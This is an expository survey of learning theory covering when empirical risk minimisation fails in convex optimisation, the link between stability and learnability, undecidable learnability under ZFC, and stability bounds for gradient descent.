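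The penalised survey loss fails this test. With λ = 1/2 and c = 0.1, the guess 0.2·eⱼ for an unanswered question j has a population risk of 0.11 and an empirical risk of 0.01. Its population risk is high enough that it stays in the class after the removal. The lowest empirical risk among the remaining guesses is therefore at most 0.01 for every n, although none of them has a population risk below 0.1. ERM over the full class still works, because h = 0 has a lower empirical risk.

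Both theorems are therefore correct, but strict consistency excludes more than Vapnik intended. The survey has no dominant hypothesis, because the best guess depends on how the respondents would answer. The all-zero population simplifies the calculations, but the stability guarantee holds for every population. A learner needs ERM to find a good hypothesis in the class it has, while strict consistency also requires accurate estimates for bad hypotheses that the learner will never choose.

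### How many examples ERM needs in d dimensions

The survey needs about 2ⁿ questions to make ERM fail on a sample of size n, so it shows only that ERM needs at least about log₂ d examples in d dimensions. For a model with a million parameters, that is about 20 examples. Uniform convergence gave an upper bound of order d/ε² examples for an excess risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors, so the true requirement could have been anywhere between the two bounds.

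Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised the lower bound from log d to order d. The survey hides one of d perpendicular directions, and d dimensions have room for no more than d of those. But they have room for exponentially many directions that are merely far from parallel. Feldman took a set W of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors in which the inner product ⟨v, w⟩ of any two is at most 1/2. (The inner product of two unit vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

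Each example is a random subset V of W that contains every vector with probability 1/2. The loss is

f(h, V) = max{1/2, the largest ⟨w, h⟩ over all w in V}.

At h = 0 the loss is always 1/2, the minimum. At a vector w in W it is 1 if V contains w and 1/2 otherwise, so the population risk of w is 3/4. The probability that a given w appears in none of the n subsets is 2⁻ⁿ. There are at least 2^(d/6) vectors, so for n ≤ d/6 the probability that some w appears in none of the subsets is above 0.63, as in the survey. That w has the lowest possible empirical risk and an excess risk of 1/4.

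ERM can therefore fail on a problem with a million parameters even when it is trained on 166,666 examples. With that many examples, regularised ERM has an expected excess risk of at most 0.007 on every problem with L = B = 1.

Feldman also addressed several ways the construction might seem artificial. Describing a random subset of W takes exponentially many bits, but a version based on error-correcting codes needs only about log d bits per example, and its loss can be computed in time proportional to d. Another version has smooth losses, without the corners that the maximum creates, and still gives an excess risk of at least 1/128.

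The same figure holds for ERM with an ℓ₁ penalty (λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates) for λ up to 1/√d. This penalty is linear where all coordinates are positive, so Feldman moved the construction into that region and cancelled the penalty by adding the opposite linear function to the loss. A linear term cannot cancel a squared-norm penalty, because that penalty has curvature.

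The Lipschitz condition also matters. Feldman showed that if the loss is convex and bounded but can be arbitrarily steep, no sample size is enough for ERM, even in two dimensions. The construction places narrow ramps around the edge of a disc, and each example includes a random half of them. For every n, there can be enough ramps that at least one appears in none of the n examples. Other algorithms can learn this type of problem from about 1/ε² examples.

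Feldman's bounds left a gap for ERM when the target error ε is small. Uniform convergence needs at least order d/ε² examples, which nearly matches the upper bound, but Feldman could prove a lower bound of only order d/ε for ERM. In the proof, V contains each vector w with probability 2ε. This gives w an excess risk of only ε, but it also takes about 1/ε times as many examples before a sampled V contains w.

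In 2023, Daniel Carmon, Roi Livni and Amir Yehudayoff proved that order d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every version of ERM, up to logarithmic factors. This settled the question and showed that ERM needs far fewer examples than uniform convergence when d is large and ε is small. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible because ERM can succeed when the empirical risk is accurate near the minimiser, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere.

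For a million parameters and a target excess risk of 0.01, with L = B = 1, the orders of magnitude are:

| What the sample must guarantee | Order of n | Value, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Success of every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Success of regularised ERM | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The worst-case excess risk of ERM is of order d/n + 1/√n. The second term dominates only when n is larger than d², so with a million parameters ERM would need about a trillion examples to match the 1/√n rate that regularisation gives at every sample size.

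The advantage of regularisation depends on convexity. For Lipschitz losses that need not be convex, over the same Euclidean ball, Cheng and colleagues proved that uniform convergence, ERM and the best possible algorithm all need order d/ε² examples, so in the worst case no algorithm beats ERM by more than a constant factor. The stability proof fails at its first step, because adding (λ/2)‖h‖² to a function that curves downwards more strongly than λ does not make it convex.

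### When every near-minimiser overfits

In Feldman's construction, h = 0 is also an empirical minimiser, and it has the lowest possible population risk. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) attributes ERM's failure to an adversarial tie-breaking rule. Feldman had asked whether the bad minimiser could be unique when d is only proportional to n, but could not see how to adapt the trick from the survey to that case.

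That trick is also weak because it relies on a tiny margin. With ten respondents, the first unanswered question is typically numbered in the several hundreds or higher, where the extra term has a weight below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the unique minimiser beats h = 0 by too little for a computer to detect in practice. A researcher who stopped just short of the exact minimum could still return a good guess.

In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) removed both limitations. For every n, they constructed a problem in d = 6n dimensions in which, with probability at least 1/2, the empirical minimiser is unique and its excess risk is at least a fixed constant. The same lower bound on excess risk holds for every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum.

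Adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss would not work. The term's average over the sample would have to favour whichever direction that sample hides, but uniform convergence holds for linear losses, so this average is close to its expectation in all directions at once and cannot favour a different direction for each sample. Burla and Livni instead built a loss whose minimiser first records the sample and then uses the record to find the hidden direction.

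Each example is a number drawn at random from 1 to 2n, so a sample of n leaves at least half the numbers unseen. The hypothesis has two blocks of coordinates, and the loss combines four ingredients:

- On the first block, it uses the error-correcting-code version of Feldman's function. There is one direction for every way of marking the numbers with plus or minus, and a direction is costly on an example if that number has a plus. The direction with minus on all sampled numbers and plus on the rest costs nothing on the sample, but it is costly on a new example at least half the time.
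- On the second block, a linear term moves the minimiser to a point whose coordinates show which numbers are in the sample.
- A convex term links the two blocks. For each marking, it takes the agreement between the marking and the second block, and subtracts a small multiple of the agreement between the corresponding direction and the first block. It then takes the largest of these values. The second block dominates, so the largest value belongs to the marking that matches the sample. Turning the first block towards the matching bad direction lowers the loss.
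- A small squared-norm term makes the minimiser unique.

The proof's lower bound on ERM's excess risk is small, below 0.006 even for the exact minimiser when the loss is scaled to L = 1. But the bound does not fall as n and d grow together, whereas the excess risk of regularised ERM tends to zero.

ERM can fail on this loss even though the loss is strongly convex, because its λ is of order n^(−3/2), which is too small to give useful stability. With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and λ = n^(−3/2), the bound 4L²/(λn) is 400. At the λ that regularised ERM uses, about 28,000 times larger, it is 0.014. For values of λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni proved that the excess risk of ERM can be of order 1/(λn^(3/2)). The stability upper bound is √n times larger, and they left open which of the two rates is correct. They also used the construction to show that gradient descent overfits if it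 runs for long enough.

Regularised ERM avoids the bad minimiser by allowing an empirical risk up to λB²/2 above the minimum, an amount of order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, this amount is 0.014, while the hypotheses that Burla and Livni proved bad are within order 10⁻⁶ of the minimum. Every convex Lipschitz problem has a good hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order n^(−1/2) of the minimum, but some problems have none within order n^(−3/2). It is still an open question whether some problem has no good hypothesis within a level between these two.

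## The 2010 theorem linking learnability to stability

Regularised ERM learns every convex Lipschitz problem because it is stable and nearly minimises the empirical risk. In 2010, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that every learnable problem, convex or not, has a learning rule with these two properties. Their theorem applies to Vapnik's general setting, which allows any set of hypotheses, any set of examples and any loss with a bounded range M. Classification, regression, clustering and density estimation are special cases.

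A rule A is an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser (AERM) if, for every distribution, the empirical risk of its output, Fₛ(A(S)), exceeds the lowest empirical risk in the class by at most η(n) in expectation, where η(n) falls to zero as n grows. ERM has η(n) = 0, and regularised ERM can have η(n) of order 1/√n. By Theorem 7 of the 2010 paper, a problem is learnable if and only if it has an AERM that is replace-one stable.

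### Stability averaged over positions

Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with a new example zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. A rule is replace-one stable with rate γ(n) if

(1/n) Σᵢ |f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − f(A(S), z)| ≤ γ(n)

for every sample S of size n, every choice of replacements and every test point z. Uniform stability limits the largest of these n changes, whereas replace-one stability limits only their average. A uniformly stable rule is therefore replace-one stable with the same γ. A replace-one stable rule may react strongly to a few examples, provided it hardly reacts to the rest.

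Betting on a coin shows why the theorem needs the weaker definition. As with any classifier that outputs only labels, a deterministic rule has a uniform stability of 1 unless it always makes the same bet. But a learner with 10,000 flips can bet on the majority of the first 100 and ignore the rest. Only replacing one of those 100 flips can reverse the bet and change the loss by 1, so the average change in loss over all positions is at most 100/10,000 = 0.01.

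### Why a stable AERM learns

Suppose A is replace-one stable with rate γ(n) and an AERM with rate η(n). As before, its excess risk is the sum of three terms: its generalisation gap, the difference Fₛ(A(S)) − Fₛ(h*), and the sampling error of h*, which has mean zero.

The expected gap equals the average stability of A, where the average now also runs over positions, because A may depend on the order of the examples. The expected gap is therefore at most γ(n). The difference Fₛ(A(S)) − Fₛ(h*) is at most the distance between A's empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk, which is at most η(n) in expectation. Hence

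expected excess risk ≤ γ(n) + η(n).

If the class has no best hypothesis, the same proof works with a hypothesis whose risk is arbitrarily close to the infimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that close versions of this result had appeared in 2005 and 2006; their main contribution was its converse.

### Why every learnable problem has a stable AERM

For the converse, let A be any rule whose expected excess risk is at most ε(n) for every distribution. A may be unstable, and its empirical risk may be far from the minimum. The proof converts A into a stable asymptotic empirical risk minimizer (AERM).

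The proof starts with the lemma that, in a learnable problem, the lowest empirical risk is a good estimate of the lowest population risk, F*, even if the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk has a high population risk. In the survey with unanswered questions, ERM can return a guess with a population risk of 1/2, but its empirical risk of 0 matches the population risk of the best guess.

To prove the lemma, draw k examples at random from S, with replacement, and run A on them. Call the result g. The probability of drawing the same example twice is at most k²/(2n), which is 0.5% for n = 10,000 and k = 10. If there is no repetition, three comparisons connect the lowest empirical risk to F*:

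1. The k examples are independent draws from D, so the population risk of g is within ε(k) of F* in expectation.
2. They are also independent draws from the distribution that gives each of the n examples in S probability 1/n. Under that distribution, the "population risk" of a hypothesis is its empirical risk on S. Since A works for every distribution, the empirical risk of g is within about ε(k) of the lowest possible.
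3. g depends on only k of the n examples. The others act as fresh test data, so the empirical risk of g is close to its population risk, with a difference of order M/√n.

Combining these comparisons and allowing for repetitions shows that the expected difference between the lowest empirical risk and F* is at most 2ε(k) + M/√n + Mk²/n. The second comparison is the step needing a rule that works for all distributions, because it applies A to a distribution made from the sample itself.

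The rule A′ runs A on the first √n examples (rounded down) and ignores the rest. Replacing an ignored example has no effect, and replacing one of the others changes the loss by at most M. Averaged over all n examples, the change is therefore at most √n·M/n = M/√n. The 2010 paper gives this rate as twice the loss bound divided by √n because it bounds the absolute value of the loss, so two losses can differ by up to twice that bound.

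The excess risk of A′ is at most ε(√n), since A′ is just A with a smaller sample. Almost all of S is fresh data for the hypothesis that A′ returns, so its empirical and population risks differ by at most 1.5M/√n in expectation. Its empirical risk is thus close to its population risk, which is close to F*, which by the lemma is close to the lowest empirical risk. A′ is therefore an AERM. With k = n^(1/4) in the lemma, the rate is

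η(n) = 3ε(n^(1/4)) + 4M/√n.

The proof does not use uniform convergence. Villa and colleagues point out that learnability makes every ERM stable in classification, but guarantees only that some stable AERM exists in the general setting.

### What the subsample costs

A′ is stable because it discards most of its data. If A has an excess risk of n^(−1/2), the guarantee for A′ is (√n)^(−1/2) = n^(−1/4). The guarantee on its empirical risk is weaker still, of order n^(−1/8), because the lemma runs A on only n^(1/4) examples. With M = 1, the bounds are:

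| n | Excess risk of A | Excess risk of A′ | Stability of A′ | Distance of A′ from the lowest empirical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |

A′ needs 100 million examples for the guarantee that A has with 10,000.

The n^(−1/8) comes from the proof, not the rule. Independent examples have no preferred order, so the first √n are a random subset of the sample. The second comparison in the lemma therefore applies directly to A′ and shows that its expected empirical risk is within 2ε(√n) of the lowest. This bound is of order n^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples, it is 0.2 instead of 0.99. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this sharper argument only for randomised rules.

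This construction increases the excess risk by an amount that depends on the size of the subsample. Running A on n^(2/3) examples instead of √n gives a stability and an excess risk that are both of order n^(−1/3), or about 0.046 with 10,000 examples. The theorem therefore gives a criterion for whether a problem is learnable, but not for how fast it can be learned. Regularised ERM is stable and keeps the 1/√n rate in convex problems, but the proof does not show that every learnable problem has a stable rule that learns as fast as its best rule.

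Defining stability by replacing an example instead of deleting it also gives a stronger guarantee. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*. There, stability means that deleting an example changes the expected loss on that example only slightly. For the same A, with 10,000 examples and M = 1, this version guarantees only that the change is below 2, which is always true of a loss with range 1. The replace-one guarantee is 0.01. The newer proof needs a fixed sample size, so it does not carry over to deletion.

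Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, however, that exact ERM learns a problem if and only if deleting a training example changes the loss on that example by an expected amount that tends to zero at a uniform rate across all distributions. Mukherjee and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2006, but only where learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent.

The result does not extend to all AERMs, as another coin-betting rule shows. This rule bets on the majority unless the count is close, when it bets on heads if the number of heads is odd and on tails if it is even. With 10,000 flips, the count is close if there are between 4,917 and 5,083 heads, which happens about 90% of the time with a fair coin. The rule is an AERM and its excess risk tends to zero for every coin. Yet deleting one head from a close sample usually reverses the bet. Whether this raises or lowers the loss on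 the deleted flip depends on the parity, so the changes nearly cancel in the average.

### Any two of three properties imply the third

A rule is consistent under a distribution D if its expected excess risk tends to zero, and it generalises if the expected size of its generalisation gap tends to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that in a learnable problem, a rule with any two of these properties under D also has the third: being an AERM, being consistent and generalising.

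This follows from the lemma, by which the lowest empirical risk is close to F*. Generalising means that the empirical risk of A(S) is close to its population risk. Being an AERM means that this empirical risk is close to the lowest one, and consistency means that the population risk of A(S) is close to F*. Each of these four gaps is at most the sum of the other three, so if any three are small, the fourth is too.

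A rule can also have just one of the properties. A rule that always returns the same hypothesis generalises, but it need not be consistent or minimise empirical risk. ERM in the survey minimises empirical risk but is neither consistent nor generalising.

Example 2 in the 2010 paper gives a rule that is only consistent. The examples are numbers between 0 and 1, the hypotheses are finite sets of such numbers, and the loss is 1 if the example belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. The best hypothesis is the empty set, since its loss is always 0. The rule returns the empty set if some number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise returns the sample itself.

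If D is continuous, no number repeats in the sample. The rule then returns a set with an empirical risk of 1, the worst possible, and a population risk of 0, the best possible. If D is discrete, a sample without repeats is likely only when D spreads its probability over so many numbers that the n sampled ones account for little of it. The excess risk is of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, for every discrete distribution. The rule therefore learns the problem, although it is unstable and its empirical risk is not a reliable estimate of its population risk. This cannot happen in learnable classification problems, because uniform convergence makes every rule generalise.

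Example 1 has the same examples and hypotheses but the opposite loss, which is 1 if the example lies outside the set. Under a continuous D, every finite set has population risk 1, so every rule has zero excess risk. ERM returns a set that contains the sample, so its empirical risk is 0. ERM is therefore a consistent AERM with a generalisation gap of 1, which would be impossible if the problem were learnable.

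This gives a way to prove that a problem is not learnable. In classification, it is enough to find distributions on which ERM fails. In the general setting, some other rule might still succeed when ERM fails, but finding a single distribution with a consistent AERM that does not generalise proves that no rule can learn the problem.

### A stable ERM that sometimes fails completely

Theorem 7 concerns expected values. A rule can have a small expected excess risk and still return a very bad hypothesis on a few samples. In Example 3, every ERM does this.

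Each example has a number x from a continuous distribution on [0, 1] and two independent fair signs, y and s, each +1 or −1. There are two good hypotheses, one with loss y and one with loss −y, so both have a population risk of 0. A bad hypothesis consists of a set of k numbers and a sign. Its loss is 1 if x is outside the set, and s/(2k) times the hypothesis's sign if x is inside. A new x has zero probability of landing in a finite set, so every bad hypothesis has a population risk of 1.

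If the y signs in the sample do not balance, one of the good hypotheses has a total loss of −1 or less, while no bad hypothesis has a total below −1/2, so ERM returns a good hypothesis. But if n is even, the y signs balance with probability about 0.8/√n, and both good hypotheses have a total loss of 0. Unless the s signs balance too, a bad hypothesis that contains exactly the sampled numbers and has the right sign has a total below 0, so every ERM returns a bad hypothesis, with an excess risk of 1.

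This happens on 7.3% of samples of size 100 and 0.8% of samples of size 10,000. The expected excess risk and the average stability are both of order 1/√n, as in many well-behaved problems. But the probability of failure drops below one in a thousand only at about 640,000 examples, whereas in learnable classification problems the probability of a large excess risk falls exponentially with n.

A standard technique that Robert Schapire published in 1989 avoids the problem by changing the rule. Given 9,000 examples, the new rule splits them into nine parts of 1,000, runs ERM separately on eight of them, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the ninth. Each run fails with probability 0.025, so all eight fail with probability about 10⁻¹³. The ninth part easily separates good hypotheses from bad ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this works for any learnable problem, although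 the original rule must run on smaller samples.

### Randomised rules and a generic algorithm

The stable rule A′ depends on the order of the examples, since it treats the first √n differently from the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left open whether the stable AERM could always be chosen to ignore order. The coin example shows that this is not always possible with a deterministic rule.

If a rule ignores the order of the flips, its bet depends only on the number of heads. If it also learns, then for large n it bets on tails when every flip is tails and on heads when every flip is heads. So there is some k for which it bets on tails with k heads and on heads with k + 1. In a sample with k heads, changing any of the n − k tails to a head reverses the bet, and in a sample with k + 1 heads, changing any of the k + 1 heads to a tail reverses it. Since (n − k) + (k + 1) = n + 1, at least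 one of these samples has more than n/2 flips that reverse the bet when changed. The rule's replace-one stability is therefore above 1/2, however large n is.

Randomisation removes this obstacle. A randomised rule returns a probability distribution over hypotheses, and its loss is the expected loss of a hypothesis drawn from that distribution. One such rule runs A on every subset of √n examples and picks one of the resulting hypotheses at random, ignoring the order of the examples. Each example belongs to a 1/√n share of the subsets, so replacing it changes the expected loss on any point by at most M/√n, which gives the rule uniform stability γ = M/√n.

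The rule's empirical risk is also within 2ε(√n) of the lowest on every sample. A problem is therefore learnable if and only if some randomised rule is uniformly stable and nearly minimises empirical risk on every sample. If the problem is convex, a deterministic rule can do the same by averaging the hypotheses instead of picking one at random.

Since both conditions now apply to every sample and do not involve the unknown distribution, a learner could in principle search for such a rule. For a given n, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to go through all randomised rules that ignore order and choose one that minimises

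(largest distance from the lowest empirical risk on any sample) + (uniform stability).

The random-subset rule is a candidate with value at most 2ε(√n) + M/√n. The selected rule's value is no higher, and by the easy direction of the theorem, its expected excess risk is at most that value. The 2010 paper gives a looser bound of 4ε(√n) + 4M/√n. The search can be run without knowing A or ε, so this one procedure learns every learnable problem.

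The objective resembles regularised ERM, with instability as the penalty. Minimising only the distance from the lowest empirical risk gives plain ERM, and minimising only the instability gives a rule that ignores the data.

The coin problem can be solved by hand. With 10,000 flips, the best rule bets on heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at about 4,859 heads to 1 at about 5,141. Each additional head in that range raises the probability by 0.0035, which is the uniform stability. The rule's empirical risk also exceeds the minimum by at most 0.0035. The expected excess risk is therefore at most 0.0071, or 0.71/√n, so the generic algorithm achieves the best possible order in this problem.

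In other problems the search quickly becomes infeasible. In the spam example, a message has one of three link counts and is either spam or not, which makes six kinds of message. A sample of 100 messages can take about 97 million forms, and the search must choose probabilities for the four filters on each of them. If the set of possible examples is infinite, so is the number of unknowns. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for a practical version of the search, and whether regularised ERM works for every learnable problem.

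### Multiclass problems where the choice of ERM matters

They also asked whether any well-known application is learnable without uniform convergence. Classification with very many labels turned out to be one. In *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (2013, first version 2011), Daniely, Sabato and colleagues showed that some ERMs can learn certain multiclass problems on which other ERMs fail.

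In a simple example of such a problem, a courier has an unknown delivery zone and the input is an address. If the address is in the zone, its label is a map of the whole zone. Otherwise, its label is "not served". A hypothesis is a possible zone. One address inside the zone reveals the answer, so a sample is difficult only if every label is "not served".

Given such a sample, a cautious ERM returns the empty zone. If the true zone contains a share p of all addresses, the empty zone has error p, and the ERM returns it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so with 100 examples the expected error is below 0.004 for every p. A reckless ERM returns the zone made up of every address not in the sample. This also fits the sample perfectly, but if the true zone is empty and addresses rarely repeat, it is wrong about almost every new address. Its generalisation gap, and hence its average stability, is close to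 1.

Theorem 7 guarantees that a learnable problem has a stable asymptotic empirical risk minimiser (AERM), and in this case one of the exact minimisers is stable. Daniely and colleagues proposed a principle for designing good empirical risk minimisers (ERMs) and used it to prove tight bounds for classes that are unchanged when the labels are permuted.

Even a well-chosen ERM may use more examples than necessary. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, proved that a generic multiclass learner that needs as few examples as possible must sometimes return a predictor from outside the hypothesis class, which no ERM can do. Theorem 7 covers only rules that return a member of the class, so it does not apply to these learners unless one first enlarges the class.

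In 2022, Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved that, for learners that may output a predictor outside the class, a multiclass hypothesis class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, even with infinitely many labels. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had introduced this quantity, which is the multiclass counterpart to the VC dimension for such learners.

### Why no dimension characterises learnability in general

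Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the existence of a stable AERM was a less elegant condition than finite VC dimension, and hoped for a more combinatorial one. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, proved that no condition of the usual kind exists. They found a problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC).

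The problem has the same loss as Example 1, so the learner must again find a finite set that contains most of the probability. But D must now be concentrated on countably many points, which excludes the continuous distributions that made learning impossible in Example 1.

If the examples are natural numbers, a learner can easily solve the problem by returning all numbers from 0 up to the largest in the sample. By symmetry, a new number exceeds all n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so with 99 examples the expected excess risk is at most 0.01.

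This rule works because every natural number has only finitely many predecessors. No ordering of the real numbers has that property. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of reals. If it is true, there is an unusual ordering of the reals in which each number has only countably many predecessors.

In that case, two sampled numbers determine a finite set that contains the whole sample. The first is x, the sampled number that comes last in the unusual ordering. Only countably many numbers precede x, so they can be put in a numbered list, which includes all the other sampled numbers. The second is the sampled number furthest down this list. The finite set consists of x and the list up to and including the second number. A rule that combines the sets from all pairs in the sample has an expected excess risk of at most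 2/(n + 1).

If more infinite sizes lie between the natural numbers and the reals, the rule needs more than two numbers. If there are infinitely many such sizes, no rule works. ZFC does not determine how many there are, so it does not determine whether the problem is learnable. Theorem 7 remains true, but whether a stable AERM exists is then also undecidable.

Any rule that learns this problem must be non-measurable. For a measurable rule, we can calculate the probability that a new point, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], lands in the returned set. That probability is zero because the set is finite. But the subsampling argument in the 2010 lemma shows that a measurable rule that learned the problem would need this probability to be close to 1. Learnability is undecidable here only because its definition allows arbitrary functions.

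Ben-David and colleagues also concluded that no dimension of finite character can characterise learnability in the general setting. A dimension has finite character if a finite number of examples and hypotheses is enough to demonstrate that it is at least d. The VC dimension has this property, since d points and the 2ᵈ hypotheses that label them in every possible way are enough. Two versions of set theory can contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets, so a dimension of finite character has the same value in both, even though the problem is learnable in only one of them.

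The commentary *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) points out that this does not affect the VC dimension's role in binary classification. It also concludes that the general definition of learnability is too broad to guarantee a dimension, and that narrowing the definition enough to exclude all undecidable cases is very hard.

In bandit learning, the learner chooses actions and sees only the rewards of the actions it chose. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no dimension of finite character characterises learnability in this setting, even among classes whose learnability can be settled in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

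In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (November 2026), Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra found an undecidable problem in which it is decisive whether the rule is deterministic or randomised. The learner sees only positive examples, must return a member of the class, and is penalised for errors on both positive and negative examples. The class contains every set with a single point, and every set formed by adding one of the markers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to a huge set A.

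Suppose all the sampled points lie in A. Returning a single point misses most of the positives, while returning A with a marker bⱼ risks a false positive, because bⱼ may be a common negative example. A randomised learner picks j at random from a long list, so it is unlikely to pick any particular marker. A deterministic learner has to make j vary with the sample. If A is large enough, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees an infinite part of A on which the learner's choice is the same for every set of n distinct points. The learner then fails on some distribution over finitely many of those points. For some sizes of A, ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic learner exists, although the class has a VC dimension of only 2.

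*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) shows that a class has a stable learner in this model exactly when it has bounded VC dimension and meets the strictest of the paper's conditions on the points that a sample forces to be positive.

The undecidable cases arise only when the set of possible examples is very large. Ben-David and colleagues proved within ZFC that on every countable domain, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a deterministic positive-only learner exists. Data that a computer stores as finite strings form a countable domain. The finite-set problem is also learnable on any countable domain, because one can number the possible examples and apply the rule for natural numbers.

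## The stability of gradient descent, 2016 to 2026

Regularised ERM needs the exact minimiser of its objective, and the generic algorithm of 2010 needs a search that no computer could finish. In practice, most training reduces the loss through many small steps and stops before reaching a minimum. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that this procedure can be stable without a regularisation penalty, provided the steps are few and small enough.

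Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from a fixed hypothesis, usually 0. At each step it draws one training example zᵢ at random and updates the current hypothesis hₜ to

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ηₜ∇f(hₜ, zᵢ).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the loss on zᵢ rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The designer chooses the step size ηₜ, which is unrelated to the AERM rate η(n). If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, the gradient has length at most L, so a step moves the hypothesis by at most ηₜL. If a step leaves the hypothesis set, the algorithm returns to the nearest point in the set. T is the number of steps, and n steps make up one pass over the data. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all n examples at every step.

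Earlier guarantees for SGD, like the one for Zinkevich's online algorithm, covered only a single pass over the data, because an example is fresh test data only the first time the algorithm uses it. Stability bounds can also cover multiple passes.

### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, has Lipschitz constant L and is β-smooth. A loss is β-smooth if moving h by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, which excludes losses with corners. As with the randomised rules of 2010, γ limits the change in loss, averaged over SGD's random choices.

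Run SGD on two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, with the same starting point and the same sequence of random positions. At each step there are two possibilities:

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws an example that both samples contain. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same function, and if ηₜ ≤ 2/β, the distance between them does not grow. In one dimension, the step maps h to h − ηf′(h). The derivative of this map is 1 − ηf″(h), which lies between −1 and 1 because f″ lies between 0 and β.
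2. With probability 1/n, SGD draws the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηₜL/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L, to turn a distance into a change in loss, gives

γ ≤ (2L²/n) · Σₜ ηₜ.

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. One pass with steps of size 1/√n gives γ ≤ 2L²/√n, or 0.02 for L = 1 and 10,000 examples. The bound cannot be improved in general. With the coin-betting loss −Lzh and no limit on the size of h, every draw of the replaced flip separates the runs by exactly 2ηL, and no later step reduces the gap.

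If the loss is also strongly convex with parameter λ, a small enough constant step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ. This shrinkage offsets the growth once the expected distance reaches 2L/(λn), so γ is at most 2L²/(λn) however long SGD runs. Exact regularised ERM has the same bound.

### Training error against stability

An algorithm that takes no steps is perfectly stable and learns nothing. To find the right amount of training, Hardt and colleagues combined their bound with a classical result of Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. Suppose SGD starts at 0, uses a constant step size η and returns the average of the hypotheses it visits. The expected empirical risk of this average is within B²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 of the minimum. Averaging also halves the stability bound, to ηTL²/n. Therefore

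expected excess risk ≤ B²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηTL²/n.

With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound comes to:

| Passes | Step size η | Distance from the lowest empirical risk | Stability | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0115 | 0.0058 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0505 | 0.1 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 0.0076 | 0.0069 | 0.014 |

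The product ηT limits how far SGD can move from its starting point. Increasing ηT reduces the first term of the bound and increases the last term proportionally. The two terms balance when ηT is of order B√n/L, and each is then of order LB/√n, the best possible order in the worst case. In this calculation, ηT plays the same role as 1/λ in regularised ERM, because stopping early keeps the hypothesis near 0, as a penalty would.

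Ten passes with a step size of 0.01 give a much worse bound than one well-tuned pass, but ten passes with smaller steps give a slightly better one. With the best step size, the bound falls from 1.73·LB/√n after one pass towards 1.41·LB/√n as the number of passes grows. The stability bound is larger by a small constant factor than the LB/√n from the older single-pass argument, but it covers any number of passes.

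### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a gradient step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. With β = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the product of these factors is about e¹⁰⁰, so the bound is useless. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the usual remedy is to make the step sizes fall as 1/t. The sum of the steps then grows like log T, so the product, which is roughly exp(β·Σηₜ), grows only polynomially in T.

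Hardt and colleagues add an observation about timing. SGD has probability at most t₀/n of drawing the replaced example within its first t₀ steps, and until it does, the two runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are usually small. For a smooth loss between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t, choosing the best t₀ gives a stability of order

T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n.

With β = c = L = 1, the full bound is about 2.8·√T/n. For n = 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten, and it stays below 1 for about 1,250 passes.

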